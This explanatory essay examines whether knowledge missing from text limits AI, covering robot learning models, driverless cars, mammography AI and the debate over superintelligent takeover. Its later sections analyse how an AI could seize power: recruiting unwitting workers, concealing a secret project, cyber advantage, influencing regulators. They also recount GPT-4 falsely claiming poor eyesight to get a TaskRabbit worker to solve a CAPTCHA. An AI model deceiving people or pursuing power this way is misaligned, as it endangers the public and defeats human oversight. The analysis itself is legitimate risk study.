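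The results at the support company were more encouraging, as new agents learned faster with the tool and seem to have been less likely to quit. But the study covered one firm over a fairly short period, and its data did not show whom the company later hired. By the study's estimate, the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. If a firm saved those hours by hiring fewer beginners, it would later have fewer experts to learn from.

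### Keeping the knowledge current

Captured knowledge goes out of date at very different speeds. Ways of encouraging a child who has made a mistake will probably change little in ten years, but at the rate of change DEC estimated for its expert system XCON, only about 30% of the product knowledge would still be right after two years.

Logs are easier to keep up to date than interviews because new ones accumulate without anyone having to ask questions. But when a product changes, a model trained on old chats may keep recommending the old fix until people have found a new one and used it often enough for the model to learn it. The support company's products were fairly stable, so the study provides little evidence of how the tool would have performed if they had changed rapidly.

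The tool may also degrade the examples it learns from. The best agents followed its suggestions more often over time, even though the suggestions made their chats slightly worse. If these agents stop working out their own solutions, later versions will learn largely from earlier versions' advice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of such a decline, but they studied the tool's first months.

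If a company records whether each fix worked, it can still tell when old advice has begun to fail, but someone has to find new advice that works. An AI could try alternatives where a mistake would do little harm, such as helping with a forgotten password, but a company would be less willing to let it experiment with a customer's payroll taxes.

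## Can machines acquire skill from video, sensors and practice?

Screen recordings and chat logs capture work that people do at a computer. Bakers, plumbers and surgeons leave few such records, and what they write about their work contains little of the skill. A bread recipe may include an instruction to knead the dough until it is smooth and elastic, but leave out how hard to push or how strongly the dough should resist.

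People seldom write down force, touch and timing, partly because they are hardly aware of them. In 1984 the Swedish physiologists Roland Johansson and Göran Westling measured how people hold a small object between finger and thumb. Their subjects gripped it only slightly harder than they had to, used more force on silk than on sandpaper, and tightened their grip within about a tenth of a second if it began to slip. Few people could give these figures for their own hands, but the instruments recorded them easily, so a machine might learn a skill from such records even if the people who have it can't describe it. Dreyfus would have doubted that a machine could do this without a human body.

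### From camera image to motor command

Many of the newest robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from the company Physical Intelligence. If someone tells a two-armed robot to peel a cucumber, it works roughly like this:

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, with some frames from the last few seconds and the current position of every joint.
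2. A vision-language model, which has already learned from text and pictures on the web, interprets the images in light of the instruction.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, plans the next 50 movements, which take one second on most of the company's robots.
4. A simple controller turns each planned position into commands for the motors.
5. After 15 or 25 movements, the robot switches to a new plan based on newer images, so it can respond if the cucumber rolls away.

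The action expert starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement in five steps. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, gives the formula for a similar model. In training, the developers take a recorded movement a and some random noise ε, and mix them:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network receives the mixture and learns to predict a − ε, the change from the noise to the movement. To generate a movement, it starts from fresh noise and takes five steps, each adding a fifth of the predicted change. If a joint should turn by 10 degrees and the random start is −5, the change is 15, and the five steps lead to −2, 1, 4, 7 and 10.

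The random start matters because most tasks can be done in several ways. A hand can reach around a cup on the left or the right, but a network that learned the average of its examples would go through the middle and knock the cup over. Different starting points let the model settle on one side.

Language is often too vague to guide a movement. "Open the fridge door" does not specify how to grasp the handle, and Ai and colleagues note that the look of a neatly folded T-shirt is hard to put into words. Physical Intelligence therefore trained a second model to generate a picture of what the cameras should see a few seconds later, which the robot then tries to match.

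### Where robots get their practice

The most direct training data comes from people who steer a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. This method is slow and expensive, occupies a robot, and tends to cover a narrow range of tasks. A cheaper method is to give people a handheld gripper with a camera to use at home or at work. Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of such data to train a model. It then trained the model on about 10,000 more hours, mostly from real robots, to teach it to control their arms and follow ordinary instructions.

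A robot can fail a million times in a simulator without breaking anything. But simulators imitate cloth, liquids and friction imperfectly, so a skill that works in simulation may not work in the real world. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) describes a model whose main training included no simulation.

Robots also learn from their own attempts. π0.7's training data included failures, which would normally teach a model to fail. People marked the mistakes and graded the attempts from 1 to 5, and the model was given these labels with the recordings. When the robot is working, its operators ask for a grade of 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding test, adding lower-quality demonstrations could make the model worse without these labels, but kept improving it with them. π0.7 also learned from recordings of the company's earlier models, which had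 practised making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes by reinforcement learning, and it did about as well as these specialists.

### What film leaves out

Video of people at work is much more plentiful than any of this, but it does not record their movements in a form that a robot can copy. To infer these movements, researchers can track the joints of a hand and convert its path into one for a gripper. They can also train a network to learn its own code for the change between one frame and the next, then use a small amount of robot data to match that code to real commands.

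Another method is to train a model on a small set of videos whose actions are known, then use it to label the actions in other videos. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI did this for the video game Minecraft in *Video PreTraining* (2022). They paid people to play for about 2,000 hours, recorded their keyboard and mouse inputs, and trained a model to work out those inputs from the footage. That model then labelled 70,000 hours of online video, from which a second model learned to chop down trees and make tools.

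Minecraft suits learning from video because nearly every key press has a visible effect. But a hand may look the same when it grips a jar a little harder. The information limit that applies to text also applies to video. If two forces produce the same picture, a model cannot learn from any amount of video which one to use. Video also leaves out invisible causes, such as the smell that made a cook turn down the heat.

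Online videos contain no touch data. A robot can make up for some of this by trying different grips, and engineers can fit touch sensors to its fingers, but recordings from one kind of sensor may not suit another. Touch may also be less necessary than it seems. The robot model π0.7 receives only camera images and joint positions, yet it can fold laundry and make espresso. Joint positions do carry a little information about contact, since a gripper that stops before it has fully closed is probably holding something.

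### Robot experience compared with text

Generalist AI trained GEN-1, the predecessor of GEN-1.5, on half a million hours of real-world data, according to The Robot Report. This appears to be the largest published total for a 2026 robot model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour, so reading 10 trillion would take 500 million hours, a thousand times the duration of the robot data.

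Another way to compare robot data with text is to count movements. GEN-1.5 issues 100 commands a second, so half a million hours contain 180 billion commands, about one for every 55 tokens of text. This probably overstates the amount of robot data, because each command is nearly the same as the one before. The reading comparison has a different weakness, since an hour of handling objects may teach more or less than an hour of reading.

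The robot collection's half a million hours equal about 85 years of human life at 16 waking hours a day, and people learn to fold a shirt in much less time. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* (2026).

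### What robots could do in 2026

Generalist AI's results suggest that much of this effort comes before the robot meets a particular task. Its model GEN-1.5 attempted ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet, after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. It succeeded 59% of the time, and 83% after brief extra training on five minutes of demonstrations per task. The company points out that showing someone how to press two Lego bricks together is much easier than explaining it.

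Some of the robot's behaviour went beyond the demonstrations. After training on five minutes of demonstrations in which people swept a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot used a banana as a brush. When it had a dustpan instead, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. These are selected examples, and Generalist AI says that skills learned from one demonstration are more brittle than those learned with extra training.

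Physical Intelligence tested whether its model π0.7 could fold a shirt with a large industrial robot for which it had no folding data. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours operating robots but had never folded shirts with this one, succeeded in 80.6% by remote control. The model therefore adapted to the unfamiliar robot about as well as expert operators did at first, but most people could fold the shirt far more easily with their own hands.

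Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot. They acknowledge that with so much training data, nobody can be sure which tasks are really new.

π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but it managed when someone talked it through the steps, such as "open the air fryer". The company then used those spoken steps to train a model that gave the instructions itself, and this worked about as well as the human coach. It supports Pavese's point that whether instructions are enough depends on what the learner can already do. Once a robot has the basic skills, people can teach it some new tasks in words.

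Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how the model can make a humanoid robot walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. The company's figures, reported in *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* (Humanoid Guide, 2026), show that its skill with objects is uneven.

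| Task | Robot's hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Five fingers | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | Five fingers | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five fingers | 36% |
| Inserting parts precisely | Two-fingered gripper | 90% |
| Picking up and placing objects | Two-fingered gripper | 74% |

The two light bulb tasks use the same hand and similar movements, but to screw a bulb in, the robot first has to line up the threads, which people do largely by feel. The gap may therefore reflect a lack of touch, or taking things apart may be easier than putting them together.

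### Does more data help predictably?

Xiaomi trained versions of its model on different amounts of handheld-gripper data, gave them all the same further training, and tested them on putting away shoes, packing a bag, and tidying a table and a sofa. Their training had covered these tasks, but not the test rooms or objects.

| Hours of gripper data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
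| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

From 2,500 hours upwards, each doubling of the data cut failures by about a fifth, much like an 80% learning curve in a factory. Three data points are not enough to establish a law, but if the pattern held, cutting failures from 25% to 1% would take about 15 more doublings, or over half a billion hours. Larger amounts of general data therefore probably won't make robots reliable. Extra training on the task itself is much quicker, and Generalist AI reports that GEN-1 exceeded 99% success on some tasks that way.

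Generalist AI also found that GEN-1.5's errors in predicting the next movement kept falling through eight months of training. But the company changed the model's design and training methods during that time, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from data.

Success rates are lower on harder tests. On RoboDojo, a set of more than 42 simulated tasks, Xiaomi's model succeeded 14% of the time on average, the highest rate among the ten systems in the paper. On open-ended instructions, it succeeded less than 4% of the time.

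### Outside tests and a surprise from language models

XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, runs a test of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time in November, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Over 480 attempts, that improvement is far too large to be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. No model had succeeded at the T-shirt task in 143 earlier attempts.

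GPT-6.2 Astra is a general model, not one built for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot tests into a ranking, and in November language models took first and second place, ahead of every dedicated robot model. On five tests that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

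This suggests that bodily skill depends partly on general knowledge. Many failures that look clumsy may be mistakes about what to do next or what has just gone wrong, and a model with broad knowledge makes fewer of those mistakes. But the models may have learned to tie knots partly from images and video, which OpenAI uses to train them along with text.

### Driving and reading mammograms

Robots that handle objects are still at an early stage, but machines already use sensors to do some skilled work outside the laboratory. Waymo's driverless cars learned from cameras, radar and laser scanners. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

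In November 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

The two findings are compatible, because closures make up a tiny part of 270 million miles. A machine can constantly practise keeping a safe distance and braking in time. But a driver can understand why a line of patrol cars is blocking the road only by knowing what the police are trying to do, which is closer to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. The incident suggests that this category, the harder one in his account, is still harder for machines, though the evidence is only a handful of cars on one road.

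Radiologists, too, use a skill they cannot fully explain when they look for cancer in a mammogram, or breast X-ray. Gommers and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2026) reported a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and gave no more false alarms.

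Mammography suits machine learning unusually well because the image contains nearly everything the radiologist would look at, and a biopsy or later diagnosis often shows whether a reading was correct. A model can therefore learn from outcomes as well as from experts' opinions, and may find signs that no expert has noticed. But radiologists took part in both arms of the trial, so the results do not show how well the AI would do alone.

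### Laboratories with fewer hands

Automated laboratories avoid some of the need for manual skill. A machine that dispenses a fixed volume of liquid does not have to learn how a technician holds a pipette. The approach is the same as in Autor's example of the warehouse that brings its shelves to the workers.

*GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an experiment with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free synthesis makes a protein by mixing the working parts of cells, without keeping any cells alive. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, Ginkgo's machines prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making one protein by about 40% compared with the best earlier method.

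People still prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and improved the procedures. They had also built the laboratory, which took plenty of skill. The task also suited automation because it consisted of mixing liquids and measuring how strongly the protein glowed. In OpenAI's earlier experiment with living bacteria, a robot got far fewer colonies than the scientists did. An automated laboratory could do much of the handwork for a novice who relies on a chatbot, but only for procedures that someone has already adapted to the machines.

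### Copying a learned skill

A robot's skill is stored as numbers in a file, so it can be copied to every identical machine within minutes. A technician who has learned to judge healthy cells by eye cannot copy that ability into a colleague. A company can also keep the file after switching off its robots, and so avoid the loss of know-how that Lockheed suffered when it laid off workers.

Copying is harder if the machines differ, because the same commands produce different movements in arms of different length, weight or reach. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced motion transfer, a technique that lets a model learn from several kinds of robot together. Parada reports that the smaller version of Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Results vary by robot. According to Google DeepMind (2026), with more hours of data for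 each task, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on one new robot and from 24.4% to 75.6% on another.

Some developers hope to do without new examples. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) presents a model that the company says can control two-armed robots it has never encountered. Physical Intelligence's shirt test is firmer evidence because it includes a success rate and a comparison with humans. π0.7 also adapted what it had learned. Operators of the smaller robots usually tilt the gripper to pick up cloth, but on the larger robot the model lowered the gripper straight down, which suited that robot's arms better.

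Mistakes spread in the same way as skills. If one human driver misreads a road closure, the next may not, but cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake. Waymo therefore had reason to pause freeway rides in every city, including those where nothing had gone wrong. Once its engineers have a correction, they can send it to the whole fleet.

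## How far do these gaps limit the power of an AI that has read everything?

Missing knowledge can limit an AI in three ways. It caps what the AI can achieve if the AI could never get the knowledge or do without it, even with help. It only delays the AI if the AI could learn what it needs by experiment or practice. It makes the AI dependent on people who have the knowledge if they could use it on the AI's behalf but might refuse.

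The same gap in written knowledge can affect some AIs more than others. Suppose an AI wants advanced computer chips, and the engineers at one factory know unwritten tricks for making them. If the AI has its own factory, it might rediscover the tricks in three years. If it can pay the engineers, it could have chips this month, but only for as long as they agree to make them. The gap is a hard limit only if the AI can do neither, though a three-year delay is just as limiting if a rival needs only two years.

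### Arguments for a limit

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues for a cap based on chaos theory rather than craft. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. After about 10 days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on past climate. More precise measurement helps little. If an error doubles every day and starts at a thousandth of the size that would ruin the forecast, the forecast lasts about 10 days, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only another 10 days. Quantum uncertainty also limits how precise a measurement can be, so some forecasts are impossible for any intelligence.

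Heninger and Johnson think this may apply to people too. Single neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how chaotic the whole brain is. If chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, even a superintelligence would find it hard to control a person precisely over a long period.

These gaps limit what an AI can predict, but power often depends on other abilities, such as reacting quickly. A sailor in rough water cannot forecast the waves an hour ahead, but corrects course every few seconds. An AI that noticed and reacted faster than its rivals could beat them without seeing further into the future, since they would face the same unpredictability. It might also not need to predict individuals, just as an advertiser can make money without knowing which customers will respond.

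The journalist Timothy Lee bases his argument more directly on the knowledge AI lacks. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI, he argues that chess has misled people about AI. Chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, so a program with more computing power plays better. In most other work, Lee thinks, knowledge matters at least as much as computing power, and knowledge of one subject is little use in another. Knowing a lot about French literature does not help anyone design a rocket. A physics student who has reached the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks would learn little from another 180. Further progress takes trial and error, as when Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb.

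Lee expects rocket companies, or their partners, to have the best AI for designing rockets. He also doubts that armies and arms makers would share what they know with a rogue AI. He accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost every mental task, but argues that knowledge is too widely spread for a single AI to take over the world.

AI has proved theorems that no person had proved, although Lee had suspected that it would level off near human performance on many tasks once it had absorbed what people know. Broad knowledge has also transferred better than he expected, since general language models outranked every dedicated robot model in November 2026. His point about secrecy holds up better, because being good at everything else does not give a model the contents of an arms maker's private files.

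The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these gaps will mainly delay AI. In a 2025 essay and a newsletter, both called *AI as Normal Technology*, they hold that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan writes in slides with the same title, "Learning from the internet is over." AI now has to learn by doing, which is often slow. The program AlphaZero needed only hours to learn chess by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each round of practice had to be safe enough for public roads. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies restrict for good reasons.

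Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think people are already close to the best possible performance at both.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that there may well be such a limit, but there is no reason to expect it at the human level. Forecasting has improved several times since the 1980s, first when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified unusually good forecasters and later when websites found better ways to pool predictions, so the experts of 1980 had not reached the limit. On delay, the group points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a machine that learned as efficiently would not need two decades. This comparison leaves out the sixteen or so years that teenagers have already spent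 learning how people and objects move, but it does show that driverless cars progressed slowly because of how those systems learned, not because of a fixed limit.

### How much can an AI infer?

An AI does not need to be told a fact it can derive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrated this in a 2008 short story set on an Earth where people are more intelligent. They see stars brighten or dim, one each second, for about a month and a half. The pattern contains about four million bits and turns out to be a picture from another universe. More pictures follow every ten years, and scientists gradually work out that universe's physics from them.

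The people in the story stand for an AI, and the slow aliens who send the pictures stand for its makers. The people eventually get access to the aliens' internet, read their scientific papers, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that the people can control, and all this takes three days for the aliens.

Yudkowsky also claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Nobody can test that, but he is right more generally that people extract much less from their data than it contains, as the neglected link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome showed.

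The apple is a very favourable example, though, because the same laws govern every apple. Nobody could learn a competitor's bid or the right setting of a laboratory dial by watching one fall. Yudkowsky accepts that data carries no information about a quantity it doesn't correlate with, and the same principle limits what a model can learn from text. The people in his story also had to read the aliens' papers and recruit an alien with hands. The least convincing step is that their machines worked, apparently at the first attempt, after they had tested the design only in simulation. That assumes reasoning can replace trial and error, which Lee denies.

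Even where experiments are unavoidable, better reasoning can reduce the number needed. Suppose a process has a billion possible settings, all equally likely, and only one works. A researcher whose experiments each rule out a quarter of the remaining settings needs 73 experiments, while one who designs each experiment to rule out half needs only 30. If each experiment has just two possible results, nobody can do much better than 30 on average. At a week per experiment, the better researcher finishes in about seven months instead of seventeen. A superintelligence with the same equipment would also need about seven months, unless it could run experiments side by side or find a faster kind of experiment.

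### What intelligence has to wait for

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, treats intelligence as one input among several. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares it to the pilots in an air force, where hiring more doesn't help much if there are no planes left to fly. The full essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes limits that even a very capable AI would face: cells and animals grow at their own pace, the necessary data sometimes doesn't exist, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly.

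Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He still expects biology to advance only about ten times as fast, making 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks this speedup is possible because scientists could have made many important discoveries years earlier. They had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

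A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, gives the effect of a slow step on a whole project. If a share f of the work runs at human speed and the rest runs s times faster, then

total speed-up = 1/(f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose 30% of the work in a ten-year project happens at the bench and AI does the rest 100 times faster. With f = 0.3 and s = 100, the speed-up is 1/(0.3 + 0.007), or about 3.3, so the project takes about three years. An infinitely fast AI would hardly improve on that, because the bench work alone takes three years. But if robots also made the bench work five times faster, the speed-up would be 1/(0.06 + 0.007), or about 15, and the project would take about eight months.

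Amodei did not use this formula, but it shows roughly how optimistic his estimate is. With s = 100, a tenfold speed-up requires f to be about 0.09. For that to happen, either very little of biology can be limited to its present speed, or AI has to find ways to need less of the slow work.

Several readers who replied to Amodei's essay thought he was too cautious. One asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks couldn't be sped up or avoided, given that AI would put far more intellectual work into them than civilisation ever has. Another suggested that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. That may happen, but the robots of 2026 are still slow and often fail at unfamiliar tasks.

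The formula treats f as fixed, although better planning could eliminate some experiments and many new ideas could create a need for more. It also assumes that every task can be done at some speed, so it can describe a delay but not a cap. If one small task needs a fact the AI cannot get, the project never finishes, however fast the rest goes. The formula also leaves out competition between countries, and no country gains a lead if every country's laboratories speed up by a factor of 3.3.

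### Practice, copying and easier routes

An AI can practise on many machines at once and copy what one of them learns to all the others, which human apprentices cannot do. A thousand robots can collect a thousand hours of practice in an hour. This works best for skills that are the same everywhere. What one robot learns about a faulty pump in Ohio may be useless for a pump in Osaka. If a process takes a month, a thousand robots could try a thousand versions of it at once and save many rounds of trial and error, but the first results would still take a month.

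An AI could also choose a task that needs less craft. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* popularized the idea of an AI takeover, suggested in an interview with Lee that a superintelligence could look for designs that tolerate uncertainty. A Lego brick clicks into place even if nobody has measured it, and a clever designer of molecular machines might find parts that behave similarly.

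Engineers have done something like this before. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima used a mechanism so simple that Los Alamos did not test it first, whereas the plutonium bomb had to be tested in the desert. But the simpler design moved much of the difficulty to producing highly enriched uranium, which took enormous factories.

Lee answered Bostrom with Edison's saying that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. That is a poor estimate, since the amount of work depends on the design. Bostrom's suggestion is weakened by the fact that nobody knows how often a forgiving design exists. An AI would be most likely to find one when it could choose among many goals, and less likely when it had to match a particular weapon or product that a rival already had.

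### Can an AI get people to help?

An AI that needs pipetting done could hire a person who knows how to do it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeats his definition of powerful AI, which includes the ability to direct people, order materials and run experiments through others. Lee objects that people will not want to help unless they understand what they are doing and why.

People do ordinary-looking jobs for strangers every day, and history suggests that they will often do so without knowing who or what the work is for. Most of the workers who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge during the Second World War did not know what it was for. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4, with some help from researchers, claimed to have poor eyesight and got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

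Getting an expert's judgement in secret is harder. The AI would have to describe a problem fully enough for the expert to see what mattered, and the expert might also see what the project was for. Suppose a secret project needs 50 people and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces would lower the risk, but it would also stop the workers from talking to each other. Much unwritten knowledge spreads through such conversations, and secret weapons programmes suffered badly without them.

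An AI that works openly for a government or a large company avoids most of these problems, because its employer already has staff and suppliers. Needing human help is therefore a much bigger obstacle to an AI acting against everyone's wishes than to a group of people who use AI to gain power. The engineers and soldiers carrying out that group's plan could still refuse, but they would lose this leverage as robots learned to do their jobs.

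### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics needs no laboratory or supplier, so it is the best indication of what AI can do when the physical world does not slow it down. The 10,000 or so agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours worked about 880,000 hours in total, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's, and the agents probably duplicated a lot of work. Cells, however, would take just as long to grow no matter how many agents were working.

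On 26 October, OpenAI released another computer-checked proof, this one showing that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof settles half of a second Millennium Prize problem. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November.

These proofs show that an AI can go well beyond what people have written when it can check its own results. The AI could still draw on earlier human work, since the Navier–Stokes agents could search a stored copy of the internet. In both cases, mathematicians had already chosen the problem and stated it exactly, so the AI did not have to judge what was worth proving. It also did not have to learn anything new about nature, which would have required measurements.

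### How fields compare

Few other fields have checks as quick and exact as those in mathematics. The table gives rough judgements of how much each field depends on knowledge that is missing from text.

| Field | What text tends to lack | How an AI could test a guess | Main effect of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A sense of which problems matter | Proof checker, often within minutes | Slight delay |
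| Software | Reasons behind existing code | Running the program | Short delay |
| Cyber operations | Details of the target's systems | Probing them, at the risk of discovery | Delay that recurs as targets change |
| Persuasion | What a particular person wants and whom they trust | Watching the person's reaction | Possible cap on controlling individuals |
| Laboratory science | Manual skill, causes of failure | Experiments lasting days to years | Delay and dependence |
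| Manufacturing | Process know-how, quirks of machines | Production runs lasting weeks to years | Delay and dependence |
| War | Enemy plans, skill of each side's forces | Exercises, then combat | Delay, dependence and some cap on prediction |

Some kinds of software have far more public examples than others. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues point out that students often write small operating systems and that their code is easy to find online, so the agents may have drawn on existing examples. Google did not report any check for copying. A company's ten-year-old payroll program has no such public examples, and the reasons for its oddities may exist only in the memories of its staff.

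In cyber operations, an attacker can skip much of what slows the spread of AI elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that people who want to cause harm don't need to wait for slow organisational adoption, and they base their argument on society's ability to defend itself. Defenders have an advantage in local knowledge, because they can use AI to search their own code and networks before an attacker gets in. Attacks also tend to lose their value once used, since the victim can repair the weakness and warn others. Defenders lose much of this advantage if they repair weaknesses slowly.

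A little local knowledge seems to matter for persuasion. Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 was about as persuasive as human debaters when it had no information about its opponent. When it had a few personal details, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than the human debater in about 64% of the debates with a clear winner. Changing someone's opinion in a short debate is much easier than getting them to betray an employer, so the result does not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But an AI that talks to the same person for months could learn far more about them than their age and politics.

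War combines most of the difficulties. Each side hides and changes its plans, so knowledge from last week's battle may already be wrong. An army with AI could spread a lesson from one unit to all the others within minutes, but it would still have to learn many of those lessons by fighting.

### Winning power and keeping it

An AI might need only one field with few gaps to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because a lead there could help close the gaps elsewhere. An AI far ahead in cyber operations could steal designs, money and internal documents. One far ahead in AI research could build a successor that learned manual skills from much less practice. AI Futures Project expects AI research to be the crucial field, because AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can adopt a new one at once. The group thinks a superintelligence built this way could help remove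 other obstacles, for instance by influencing the officials who regulate it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the AI. Both sides may be partly right, since some bottlenecks are rules that people could change and others are processes that take time. AI research has bottlenecks too, because training runs take weeks or months and need chips that few factories can make.

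It is also much easier to gain an advantage over one rival than over all of them. To be decisive, a cyberattack on nuclear-armed states would have to stop every one of them from retaliating, including with submarines whose positions are secret and systems that are not connected to the internet. The attacker would need current information that each state keeps secret. A mistake about one state could be fatal, and the attacker could not safely test its guesses first.

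Keeping power takes knowledge from many more fields than seizing it. In 2003 American-led forces took Baghdad in three weeks. The occupation authority then disbanded the Iraqi army and dismissed senior members of the ruling party, many of whom knew how to run the ministries, and the American-led forces spent years fighting an insurgency. Poor local knowledge had not prevented the quick victory, but it was one of the reasons, though only one, for the long fight that followed.

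Rulers can also rely on other people for knowledge they lack. Around 1900, roughly 1,000 members of the Indian Civil Service governed some 300 million people for Britain, helped by a very large number of Indian clerks, police and soldiers. An AI, or a small group that controlled one, might rule in the same way if enough people cooperated out of fear or self-interest. It could leave the repair of each water main to people who knew how to do it, but it would then depend on them.

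An AI would not need this knowledge just to cause destruction, but it would depend on it to survive. Its computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and many of the people who provide these rely on skills that nobody has fully written down. If it killed or drove away those people before robots could do their work, it would soon stop running.
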